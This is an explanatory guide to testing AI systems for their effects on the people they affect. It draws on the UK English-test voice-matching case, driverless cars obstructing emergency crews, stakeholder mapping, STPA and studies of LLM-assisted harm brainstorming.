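# Vetting AI systems for harm to the people they affect during test and evaluation

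## What it means to test an AI system for its effects on people

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about a system in a planned way, and judging that evidence, to inform a decision on building, buying or using the system. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, medical devices and software. When an AI system sorts people, scores them or advises on their cases, the evidence also has to cover what happens to those people, such as applicants, patients or travellers, most of whom never use the system themselves. An organisation that skips this part may learn about the effects years later from auditors and judges, as Britain's Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, did after 2014.

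### The English tests of 2014

From April 2011 most foreign students needed to pass an approved English test to get a British visa. One approved exam was the Test of English for International Communication, set by an American non-profit, Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed undercover film from two test centres, in which stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates and invigilators read out the multiple-choice answers. The Home Office required ETS to recheck its results. ETS ran the recordings of every speaking test since 2011 through voice recognition software to search for the same voice under more than one name.

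The numbers come from *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The software flagged 58,464 of about 66,000 tests as possible fraud. Two trained listeners then independently checked each flagged test. They confirmed 58% and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS then reviewed the overall pattern at each test centre, declared 33,663 British tests invalid and 22,476 "questionable", and cleared 2,222. The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results wherever it could identify them. By March 2019 it had taken action against 25,115 people with a flag on their record, and at least 11,356 had left the country, some 7,200 of them voluntarily and 2,468 by force. Some of these people may have left, or faced action, for reasons unrelated to the test.

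Nobody knew how often the checks flagged honest candidates as cheats. ETS had never used voice recognition on this exam, and it ran no pilot and used no control group. Five civil servants flew to the United States to see how ETS worked, but none had expertise in the technology. The Home Office did not ask an independent expert until 2016, two years after the first cancellations. By then an expert for the National Union of Students had suggested that the software might misjudge from 1% to 20% of recordings and the listeners up to 30%, which could have misclassified as many as 2,000 people. The Home Office's expert put the share of wrongful accusations well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a different ETS exam, assumed it applied to this one, and lowered it because the listeners had rejected so many matches. Neither man knew which software ETS had used or how well its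 listeners performed.

The courts have since sided firmly with the government. In the Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022), two senior immigration judges found no good reason to doubt that the evidence identified the people who had cheated. The estimates of false accusations before them were 1% and perhaps 3%. Another panel reached the same conclusion in the Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Varkey & Joseph* (2024), and the Home Office's current instructions to caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), rely on both rulings. But 1% of 33,663 results is about 340 tests, and 3% is about 1,010. Evidence can be good enough for a court to decide one case on the balance of probabilities and still leave hundreds of honest results among the invalid ones.

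Anyone in that group would have found the decision hard to overturn. People usually could not challenge it directly and had to appeal on human rights grounds, and some could appeal only from abroad. Some could not obtain the recordings. One student told the auditors that the Home Office had placed his test in Leicester, while his bank records put him in London that day. Officials answered that he could still have sent a stand-in. The missing error rate also can't be worked out from the appeals. Appellants won about 40% of those heard at the first level, but often for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as family life. When the Home Office studied the first 385 cases it lost, it found that the appellant had proved innocence in 17% and that the cheating remained unproven in 57%.

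### Kinds of testing, and the test plan

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building a system, when faults are cheap to fix. Operational testing comes closer to the decision to use the system. Ordinary users work with the finished system in realistic conditions, and evaluators judge whether it does its job. A voice matcher might do well on clean recordings in development but badly on files from a crowded test centre. The students' expert thought half of the few recordings he heard were too poor for the analysis. The US military gives the two kinds of testing to separate offices, though the operational testing office, DOT&E, plans to combine more of its work with developmental testing, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

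A test plan sets out in advance what testers will test, on whom, how, and what result counts as acceptable. For the voice checks, even a two-page plan could have specified a set of recordings from candidates whose identity nobody doubted, the largest share of those candidates that the Home Office was prepared to accuse falsely, and what to do if the share was higher. Testers read the plan to know which tests to run, and suppliers read it to know which requirements they must meet. The official who will decide on the system should read it before any results exist, because it is much easier to say how many false accusations are too many before hearing how many there were. Auditors and judges may read it years later.

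The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, is a detailed public example of guidance for such work. The Department acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, a small change of input can alter the result, and performance depends in complicated ways on the training data. It therefore wants testers involved from the start of development. It also wants them to help shape the "concept of employment", the account of how people will use the system and for what, and to test whether users trust the system too much or too little.

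The guidebook excludes AI that consists only of hand-written rules, on the grounds that ordinary software testing covers it. This exclusion makes sense for an engineer but less sense for someone testing for effects on people, because a badly written rule can cancel the wrong visa as easily as a trained model can.

The guidebook is still current, but it has never been binding. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a set of webinar slides about it, places guidebooks in a separate tier from the instructions and manuals that set requirements. The responsible office's undated web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense), states that formal policy is not yet available and refers readers to the guidebook in the meantime. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a register of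 defence purchasing rules whose latest entry dates from April 2026, lists no successor. The offices around the guidebook are less settled. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon's main AI office, whose test frameworks take up a section of the guidebook, has a new name and a redesigned website. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts asked that office to publish more, as it used to.

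### Outputs, effects and adaptation

Suppose a system judges 10,000 cases and gets 95% of them right. The percentage doesn't show what kinds of mistakes it made in the other 500. They may include false alarms, where the system flags a case although nothing is wrong, and missed cases, where it fails to flag a real problem. All 500 mistakes could fall on one group of people. And if only one case in twenty involves a real problem, a system that never flags anybody also scores 95%.

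Even a full count of both kinds of error describes only the system's output, which is a flag, score or recommendation. People are affected when somebody acts on that output. If the Home Office had treated a voice match as a reason to invite the student to a fresh test, a wrongly flagged student would have lost an afternoon and had some worry. Instead, it treated an invalid result as grounds to cancel a visa, so a wrongly flagged student could lose a degree, the fees already paid for it and the right to stay. The software's accuracy would have been the same in either case. Some people were harmed even though the system produced no output about them. When the Home Office withdrew the licences of colleges it linked to the fraud, their students had to find places elsewhere, including those who had taken a different English test.

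An output can do harm even when it is correct. *We're Not Done Yet*, part of a website on AI failures by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a psychiatrist who noticed that Facebook was suggesting her patients to one another as friends. The patients did have something in common, since they all visited the same place, but they would not have wanted a stranger to learn that.

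Often a person handles a system's output before it affects anyone, and managers tend to rely on that person to catch mistakes. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) gives reasons to doubt that this works, including an experiment in which a robot guided 42 people through a staged fire emergency. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, but 37 of them kept following it. A staged fire is very different from office work, but a plan that relies on people to catch mistakes should include a test of how well they do it. In the English-test case, the listeners rejected many matches, which counts in their favor, but how often they were right remained unknown.

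Other effects appear later still, as people adapt to the system, and the exam fraud was one of them. Once a certificate could decide a visa, a market grew up to supply it. The Upper Tribunal quotes BBC reporting that one centre sold a "guaranteed pass" for £500, about three times the official fee. The House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts' *English language tests for overseas students* (2019) calls the incentives to cheat obvious and faults the Home Office for not having seen them. Adaptation can also affect the data the software learns from. If a model learns from past investigations, and investigators look only where it directs them, its next round of training data will contain little about anywhere else.

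### How much a tester can answer for

In its 2021 paper, adapted from a longer 2020 study, MITRE proposed judging an AI system by "its impact on human beings" ahead of accuracy, false alarm rate or efficiency. MITRE credits the idea to decades of research on how people work with machines in aviation and the military. It added a large collection of failures, including the English tests, and advised involving affected communities while developers can still change the design.

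MITRE's account of the English-test case is harsher than the inquiries support. Its website says that undertrained employees checked the flags and that the government deported people in error. The National Audit Office describes a training event, experienced partners for new listeners and the removal of a few who fell short, and it concludes that the number of people wrongly identified is difficult to estimate. A larger problem with ranking impact above accuracy is that testers need the technical measures to work out the human ones. In this case nobody had a false alarm rate, and without it nobody can say how much of the hardship fell on innocent people.

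Many testers would object that effects on people are outside their job or beyond their power. They would say they have no mandate, since Parliament, not ETS, cut back the students' rights of appeal, and no test engineer could have restored them. They would also say they have little time. The Home Office told the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts that ministers wanted a "speedy and robust response", and the first action against students came four months after the broadcast. The Department of Defense warns that widening the scope of testing can raise costs and lengthen schedules. MITRE itself concedes that testers cannot anticipate everything an algorithm will do, and cites the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's worry that, as AI systems multiply and interact, the tests needed to uncover their consequences become impossible to carry out.

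The last objection is the strongest. It means testers cannot promise that a system will do no harm, but it does not excuse leaving out the harms they can find. Lack of mandate matters less than it seems, because testers only have to tell whoever settles the policy how many false alarms to expect, whom they will affect and what harm they will do. As for time, ETS was already checking 66,000 recordings. Testing a few hundred more from candidates known to be genuine, with the same pool of voices and the same listeners, would have shown whether false alarms were nearer to 1% or 20%. The Home Office has accepted that it should have sought expert assurance sooner.

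A realistic plan covers the system's errors for each group and what staff do when they see its output, and compares both with how the work is done today. For effects that appear only in use, such as adaptation, it lists what to monitor after launch and who will monitor it. It also lists what the testers left out, so that nobody later assumes they checked it and found no problems.

### An invented benefits office

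The working example from here on is a made-up case. A city benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year. Its caseworkers read them and choose which to investigate for errors or fraud. The office is considering an AI system that would choose the applications instead, though caseworkers would still investigate them.

The caseworkers are direct stakeholders, people who operate a system or use its output. The applicants are indirect stakeholders, people the system affects who never use it. So are an applicant's children, if an investigation delays the rent money. The replaced process is the way the work is done now, by people, older software or both. Here it is the caseworkers' current way of choosing cases, and it is the baseline for any comparison. It also produces false alarms and misses cases. It has pain points too, which are steps that take people's time, money or effort, or harm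 their dignity or safety. An applicant may have to send in the same payslips twice, and a caseworker may spend a morning on the phone confirming one address. Software that only chose the cases would not fix either problem.

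## Finding everyone the system affects

The list for the hypothetical benefits office already includes caseworkers, applicants and applicants' children, who are easy to identify. Others are harder to find because they tend to be outside the office or have a connection with the system that appears in no form or job description. A test team can look for them by drawing the whole workflow, from the first input to the last consequence, and asking the same questions at every step.

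### Walking through the workflow

The drawing of the benefits office's process starts before anyone opens the software. An applicant collects payslips and fills in a form, perhaps at an advice charity or with a twelve-year-old daughter translating. A caseworker enters the details. The AI system selects the application for investigation, and an investigator phones the employer and the landlord. Meanwhile, the payment is delayed and the family falls behind with the rent. The office decides, the applicant may appeal, and the result joins the records used to train the next version of the system.

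At each step the team asks:

- Who supplies the data? The applicant does, but so do the employer who issued the payslip and the charity worker who ticked the boxes.
- Who operates the system, and who checks what it produces?
- Whose case does it decide or influence?
- Who depends on that person?
- Who loses work, and who gains it? An extra investigation means phone calls for an employer and perhaps an appeal for somebody to hear.
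- Who is merely nearby? For office software the answer may be nobody. For a vehicle or a camera it is everyone on the street.

Then the team looks at the whole drawing and asks who is absent from the data. Records of past investigations cover only the applicants caseworkers chose to investigate, and people who gave up halfway through the form may have left no record. The team also asks who cannot use the system or refuse it. An applicant, for example, can opt out of the selection only by giving up the benefit.

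The answers can change what counts as a good result. MITRE's *Lessons Learned* (2020) points out that developers who think only of the end user may choose very different success criteria from those who design for the affected communities. An investigator might want more errors found per week, while an applicant would want honest people to get their money on time.

### Where the direct and indirect distinction comes from

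The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that researchers have developed since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) counts only people who interact with the technology itself as direct stakeholders. An older wording, summarised on the Public Sphere Project's website, also includes people who interact with its output. The older wording suits an office better, because an investigator may spend every day working through the list the software produces without ever opening the software.

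The survey describes fourteen methods, several of which help to find indirect stakeholders. One is to have people switch roles. In a 2010 study that the survey covers, Czeskis and colleagues asked participants to imagine being a parent who used a phone app to monitor their teenager, and then to imagine being a parent whose child had a friend monitored by the friend's parents with the app.

Another method is the value scenario, a short story about a technology in wide use over a long time. In one that Czeskis and colleagues wrote, a father named Paul secretly installs the app on his son's phone. He soon knows probably more about his son's best friend, Jon, than Jon's parents do. Jon never installed anything, and his parents don't know that another adult is reading his messages. The app also affects Paul before he uses it, because a colleague tells him that any parent without such a tool is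 negligent. An ordinary product scenario, which follows one user through one task, would probably have missed both effects.

Friedman and colleagues give two more examples from real projects. Designers of a phone app for bus passengers analyzed the stakeholders and found that bus drivers were among the most important. In a study of workers in windowless offices, screens showing a live view of the plaza outside seemed to benefit the workers but put at risk the privacy and security of the people crossing the plaza, especially the women.

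The survey recommends first drawing up a list of affected people by reasoning, then correcting it by asking people. The reasoning depends on who does it. For example, a team that has never claimed a benefit will write scenarios about the claimants they imagine. How to recruit and consult actual claimants is a separate subject.

### Ring diagrams and power-interest grids

ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, a draft guide from a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, recommends a project management tool for identifying the people a system affects, called a ring diagram or onion diagram. The company sits at the centre. Around it come the development team, the rest of the organisation, an "ecosystem" of customers, suppliers and regulators, then the consumers directly affected, and finally society, which includes government agencies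 and marginalised communities. The guide notes that people far from the centre may feel the effects of the AI but have little influence on its design.

The diagram is a useful prompt because an empty outer ring is easy to notice. It is a less useful guide to where testers should spend their time, because the sales team is in the second ring and a family that could lose its rent money is in the fourth or fifth.

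The guide also covers the power-interest grid, which makes this problem worse. The grid rates people by their power over a project and their interest in it. In the usual version, managers work closely with people who score high on both, keep powerful but indifferent people satisfied, keep interested but powerless people informed, and spend the least effort on everyone else. Power over a project has little to do with how badly it can hurt someone, although it matters to managers trying to finish the project, since a powerful opponent can stop it. People also can't take an interest in a system they haven't heard of. A benefits applicant who reads the language poorly will score low on both power and interest, and so get the least attention.

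A test team can keep using the grid to plan meetings but plan tests with different axes, such as how severe the effect could be and how easily the person could avoid it. People with little say over a system may also need protection before they will speak. Friedman and colleagues give the example of assembly-line workers and advise giving such people a way to raise concerns with as little risk as possible.

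### Robotaxis and emergency crews

The companies that put driverless taxis on American streets had considered the emergency services. Since 2018 California has required them to file a plan explaining how police and other first responders should deal with their cars, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But nobody had to report how often a car got stuck in a traffic lane or in front of a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) heard about such cases only from social media and the news.

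San Francisco firefighters kept their own record of driverless cars interfering with crews or equipment. Mission Local (2023), a local news site, published 55 of their reports, nearly all from 2023. On 22 January, a car from the company Cruise kept advancing on firefighters and their hoses until a firefighter smashed its window. On 21 March, when a windstorm brought down a record number of trees, crews filed four reports. On 7 June, a driverless car blocked a fire engine from leaving its station, and the company's remote staff took more than eight minutes to get the car moving. On 5 August, a car from Waymo, Cruise's rival, parked between a fire engine and a burning vehicle, and the crew had to walk a water-filled hose around it.

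The City and County of San Francisco's slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), put reported unexpected stops of all kinds at almost 600, probably a fraction of the total, and note that neither company disclosed its figures. That September, two members of Congress asked the federal road safety regulator to collect data on blocked lanes, retrieved vehicles and interference with emergency crews (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023).

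Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson told state regulators in August 2023 that it was not her crews' job to "babysit" driverless cars. Mission Local (2023) reported that company representatives at the same meeting offered to train first responders to disable or move the cars, but said nobody would be obliged to. Either way, firefighters had extra work that no one had asked them to take on. Three days later, the regulators approved round-the-clock paid service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked more emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. In October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit and never restored it.

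Waymo did research with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix. By December 2024, it had improved how its cars detected sirens and responded to hand signals, and had given first responders a secure way to take manual control. Waymo (2024) reported that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had confirmed the new abilities on a closed course.

On 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped across a road and an ambulance had to take another route. A few streets away, four or five more Waymos were standing at a junction with ambulances backing up behind them. City officials later testified, according to The Austin Chronicle, that police and firefighters tried hand signals for several minutes, through several changes of the traffic lights, and that the cars moved only after somebody reached Waymo's remote staff. The officials also said that Waymo had closed a much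 smaller area to its cars than the 1,000-foot radius they expected.

Children were at risk in Austin too. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the school district had ticketed Waymo 25 times from August 2025 for passing stopped school buses with their stop signs out. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall in December. In January another car passed a stopped bus because a remote worker had wrongly told it to go. No child was hit in any of these cases.

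Some evidence favours the companies. Waymo's data show its cars causing far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers do, and a CNN investigation summarised in Maxwell (2026), *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, did not dispute the benefit. Austin's officials said that the first blocked ambulance made no significant difference to patients, and a police officer drove the car out of the way within two minutes of reaching it. Blockages are also rare compared with emergency calls, of which San Francisco's busiest fire engine alone answers about 9,100 a year. But a crash rate does not include a patient waiting in a blocked ambulance. Testers would have needed a separate measure for that patient, and would first have had to list patients among the people the cars affect.

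In a letter to developers that July, NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of interference and said that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video of a Waymo in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Officials from both cities have told NHTSA that performance had slipped after earlier improvements, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. If they are right, developers need to repeat even a successful test with firefighters after software updates.

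### Overlapping groups and combined effects

Some harm appears only when many small events coincide. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. According to the county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, the cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. One stalled car is a nuisance that a remote worker can clear up, but hundreds of simultaneous requests for help overwhelmed the remote workers and also slowed the hotline for first responders.

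No test of one car, however long, would have revealed this. A tester would have needed to know how many cars each remote worker looks after, which Waymo declined to tell the city. Waymo said it had adjusted its software, given hotline staff more training and started to sort problems by urgency. California's rules now require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and to report stranded cars, including whether several failed together. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The blockage that kept a fire engine in its station for eight minutes in 2023 would not have met that threshold.

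The benefits office could face the same problem on a smaller scale. An advice charity with two advisers may be able to help five clients under investigation in a week, but not twenty.

Harm can also depend on a combination of a person's circumstances. Suppose that 1,500 of the office's 10,000 applications come from people with limited command of the language, and that 10% of these applicants miss the deadline for answering an investigator's letter. That average could hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 150 of the 1,500 also have no stable address, and half of them miss the deadline, the rate is 50% for that group and under 6% for the other 1,350. Most people who struggle with the language can get help with the letter from a friend or a charity, but only if it reaches them.

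Testers can't check every combination of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations, most of which contain too few people to measure anything. It makes more sense to choose pairs in which one circumstance removes the usual way of coping with the other, as a missing address does here.

People can also belong to several groups at once. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an urban planner who uses a simulation to judge transport plans for the area where they live. Similarly, a caseworker who claims a benefit herself belongs in two rows of the list, so adding up the rows would count her twice.

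### When to stop, and what to write down

Almost any system affects almost everyone a little, so evaluators have to limit the list. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to those the technology affects strongly, particularly where there is a moral issue, and to large groups it affects somewhat. It also matters whether people can escape the effect. A robotaxi passenger can take a different taxi next time, but a patient in an ambulance can't avoid a robotaxi that is blocking the road.

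It is safer to let a group qualify on severity alone, or on numbers alone, and to use the ability to escape to decide between close cases. Scoring all three from one to five and multiplying can rank a mild annoyance for thousands above a disaster for ten people. These rankings are guesses at this stage, and the team should expect to revise them once it has worked out the gains and losses in detail.

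To decide when to stop looking, the team can have someone new to the project walk through the workflow again. If that person finds no new group that would rank near the top, the team can move on. ForHumanity still advises treating the list as "always open", since an internal team will have missed someone.

For every group left out, the team writes down who decided this, why, and what would change the decision. Friedman and colleagues note that the reasons for leaving people out can matter as much as the reasons for including others. They matter most when something goes wrong, because an auditor can then tell whether the team considered a group and misjudged or never thought of it.

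### The benefits office's list

The table shows what the invented office might have after going through its workflow twice. Ten of its 40 caseworkers do most of the investigating, and the table lists them separately as investigators. All the figures are invented, and the severity ratings are first guesses.

| Group | Type | Connection with the system | Possible severity | Number a year | Can they avoid it? |
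|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with limited command of the language | Indirect | It may select their application; they may misread the letter that follows | High | 1,500 applications | Only by giving up the benefit |
| Other applicants | Indirect | It may select their application | High | 8,500 applications | Only by giving up the benefit |
| Applicants' children and other dependants | Indirect | They live on the money that an investigation delays | High | About 6,000 | No |
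| People who stop applying for fear of investigation | Indirect | They hear about it from others | High | Unknown | No, they have already lost the benefit |
| Interpreters, including relatives | Indirect | They explain letters and sit in on interviews | Medium | 12 paid, relatives unknown | Paid ones can decline; a child may not be able to |
| Investigators | Direct | They work through the cases it selects | Medium | 10 | Only by changing jobs |
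| Other caseworkers | Direct | They enter the data and no longer choose the cases | Medium | 30 | Only by changing jobs |
| Advice charities | Indirect | Their clients bring them the letters | Medium | 3 charities | Only by turning people away |
| Appeal staff | Indirect, unless they see its output | They hear the disputes that follow | Medium | 4 | No |
| Employers and landlords | Indirect | Investigators phone them to confirm details | Low | Unknown | Mostly, by not answering |

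Applicants with limited command of the language rank above a much larger group because they have fewer ways to get a mistake corrected. People who stop applying are high on the list, although nobody knows how many there are. They will never appear in the office's records, so the team will have to look for them elsewhere, perhaps through the charities.

The office decides not to run a separate test for employers and landlords. Its record names the manager who made the decision and explains that a call takes about ten minutes of their time. The manager will reconsider if the number of investigations rises by half, or if landlords start turning away tenants who claim benefits. The office also leaves neighbours who report suspected fraud off the list of affected people, because the system doesn't use tip-offs. If the supplier adds tip-offs as an input, the office will add both the neighbours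 and the people they report.

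## Working out what each group stands to gain or lose

The benefits office's table shows whom the system could affect, with a first guess at how badly. But a tester can't tell from a severity of "high" what to test. So the team next writes a list of concerns, which ties each possible gain or loss to a group, a cause and a way to test for it.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry covers one gain or loss for one group. It describes the chain of events by which the system would cause the effect, then how severe the effect would be, how likely it is, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it. It ends with the evidence that would confirm or refute the prediction.

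The chain of events is the most useful part, because a tester can check each link. "Applicants may suffer hardship" leaves out the events that lead to the hardship. A better version is that the system selects an honest applicant, the investigator holds back the payment, the letter asking for documents goes to an old address, and the rent falls due. A tester can find out how often each event happens, and the office can break the chain at whichever link is easiest to fix.

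The US Department of Defense's toolkit for responsible AI (RAI) offers a good model. Its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks project teams to write "statements of concern", which can be just a sentence or two long. Teams estimate the impact and likelihood of each concern, keep its priority up to date, and list possible remedies. Later, the department asks whether every statement has a way to assess it and "benchmarks of success and failure". The statements can describe opportunities as well as risks. A test plan needs both, because a list of risks alone can't show whether people will be better off.

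The instructions for these statements don't cover whether a harm can be reversed, which deserves its own line in each statement. A delayed payment and a mistaken note of fraud on an applicant's file may cause the same distress at first. The office can make the payment a week later, but the note may count against the applicant for years.

### Starting from a catalogue

The quickest way to begin is to work through an existing list of harms and benefits. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, has ten categories of harm and ten matching categories of benefit. For example, it pairs physical injury with physical health, and loss of opportunity with access to opportunity. The framework is for regulators deciding which uses of AI deserve their attention,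 but a test team can use its tables too.

The Special Competitive Studies Project lists several harms that fit the benefits office: false accusation, discrimination in social benefits, and "loss of effective remedy", which means that people can't contest a decision because they can't follow how the system reached it. A team could easily forget that last harm. The project's list of benefits is harder to use. It puts fraud detection under privacy protection, as a way to catch misuse of sensitive data, so a team thinking about false benefit claims would probably not look there.

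Another catalogue, by Shelby and colleagues, sorts harms into 20 categories under five themes. It includes non-financial harms, such as stereotyping a social group or leaving it out, but doesn't cover benefits.

Catalogues help a team avoid overlooking a whole kind of harm. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams filled in one of three prominent assessment forms for a hypothetical video chatbot. It concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. But no catalogue contains the office's letters, deadlines and rent dates, so the team still has to work out the chain of events.

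### Working backwards from a loss

Safety engineers can find such chains with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from a loss and works back through the controls that should have prevented it. Engineers first used it in industries such as aviation and energy, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration registered as a touchdown, so the computer switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

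An investigator can make the same kind of mistake by treating an unanswered letter as a sign of fraud. Suppose the invented office wants to prevent an eligible family from losing its home because its benefit arrives late. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps the team could follow.

1. **Define the loss and the hazard.** A hazard is a state of the system that leads to the loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The office doesn't control the landlord, but it does control the payment. The hazard is therefore that the office withholds an eligible applicant's payment beyond the day the rent is due. The handbook advises against vague words such as "unsafe", and against naming a cause such as "investigator error" at this stage, because that narrows the search too soon. Turning the hazard round gives a requirement: the office must pay eligible applicants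 before the rent is due, and if it fails, it must notice and put things right before the landlord acts.
2. **Draw who controls what, and what information comes back.** The manager sets the number of investigations, the AI system selects the applications, and the investigator holds or releases the payment. The investigator learns about the case from the applicant's reply. The manager learns about mistakes from complaints and appeals.
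3. **Ask how each action could cause the hazard.** An action can do so if someone takes it when they shouldn't, fails to take it when they should, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or too late. An investigator might hold the payment of an honest applicant whose payslips merely look odd, do so before the applicant has had time to reply, or leave the hold in place for two weeks after the documents have proved correct.
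4. **Ask why that would happen.** Perhaps the letter went to an old address and the investigator read the silence as guilt. Perhaps the documents arrived while the investigator was on leave, and nobody else could release the money.

At the third step, a manager may object that a supervisor already reviews every hold after ten days. According to the handbook, safeguards can fail, so the team keeps the entry and examines the safeguard too. The team can base tests directly on the stories from the fourth step. To check the last story, for example, a tester would count the days between the arrival of the final document and the release of the money.

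*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a real case similar to the invented one. Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola, which applies the written rules on who can receive welfare. The researchers interviewed or held workshops with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. Six of them marked up a map of the system, and the researchers then did the full analysis.

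One of the resulting scenarios starts with out-of-date records, a problem that ombudsman staff had raised. The program makes a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker accepts it, thinking the program simply applies the law. The citizen complains, but if staff handle each complaint separately, nobody will notice that many people have the same problem. The city's own assessment gave no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". According to de Troya and colleagues, the lack of an error rate makes it harder for the ombudsman to answer complaints and for civil society groups to challenge the program on technical grounds. A catalogue might have prompted someone to write "loss of effective remedy", but would not have shown where the remedy fails.

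The method also has gaps. None of the eight participants was a caseworker or took part as a benefits claimant, and one ombudsman employee remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. STPA doesn't cover gains, and by design it leaves out how likely a chain of events is. It is slow enough that an office might use it only for its two or three worst losses. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models for some of the work, and counts discriminatory service and social polarisation as losses alongside physical injury.

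### Writing scenarios, with and without a language model

A team can also write a fictional story about one person's encounter with the system. People have written such stories by hand for decades, but language models can now produce hundreds in an afternoon.

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a program that makes a grid with a row for each affected group and a column for each kind of mistake, such as a false alarm or a missed case. For each cell, the program writes the beginning of a story ("imagine you are a job applicant"), and a person or language model completes it by describing a harm. The researchers gave these beginnings to 98 crowd workers and to GPT-3, an early language model, for five hypothetical systems, including ones for hiring, lending and diagnosis. They collected 4,113 answers and judged only 7% of them meaningless.

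People and the model together identified more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the lending system, the crowd averaged 9 distinct kinds of harm per group and the model about 10, but together they reached almost 14. False alarms and missed cases led to different harms in most scenarios, which is a good reason to give them separate entries. Whether a mistake happened once or repeatedly made no significant difference to the answers. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their wording was too subtle, but the lack of difference is worrying because San Francisco's stalled robotaxis did the most damage when many stalled at once.

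*ECHO* (2025) uses a similar grid with types of bias as its columns, and has people and language models choose the harm from a multiple-choice list. This makes the answers easy to count but excludes harms that aren't on the list.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people writing instructions for a language model. It shows them news reports of related incidents and an editable branching diagram of uses, affected people and harms. The researchers tested it on 42 people at Google, mostly software engineers and product managers. Participants listed about four more harms with the tool than with a document that combined Microsoft's harm guide and Shelby's taxonomy. Some of the difference is to be expected, because the tool suggests harms that the user only has to accept. But when participants later worked on a new case without help, those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than they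 had at the start, while those who had used the document showed no improvement. More of the Farsight users also began by considering who would use the system and how, instead of what might break.

The extra harms were no more severe or likely than the others. The participants also disagreed about what a harm is. The tool suggested that pupils who don't use a maths app might feel left behind. Some participants thought this important, while others refused to count harm to people who never use the app. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velazquez criticises checklists and impact assessments for assuming that everyone who fills them in understands harm the same way. The benefits office should decide before it starts whether to count harm to people who never come into contact with the system, because they include people who stop applying for fear of investigation.

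All these tools may be less useful for specialised systems. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops, five of them with an AI assistant, for 54 people in total. When the subject was a chatbot companion, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks, against 80 for those without, and 68 benefits against 29. Raters also found the assisted teams' ideas more plausible. When the subject was a system for allocating kidneys, the teams listed 46 risks with the assistant and 42 without, and most ratings hardly differed. The assistant's risks were mainly about the limits of the model, while people thought more about long-term effects and whole institutions. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed, so an assistant using one of those may do better on kidney allocation. The raters worked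 in law or AI engineering, not transplant medicine, so they might not have recognised some good ideas.

In the chatbot workshops, people who had worked with the assistant felt less anxious and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend, although they had learned nothing about how well the chatbot worked. A test team should watch for this effect, because a long list with a remedy beside each risk can make the team feel that it has already dealt with the risks. Some participants also admitted to being less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short.

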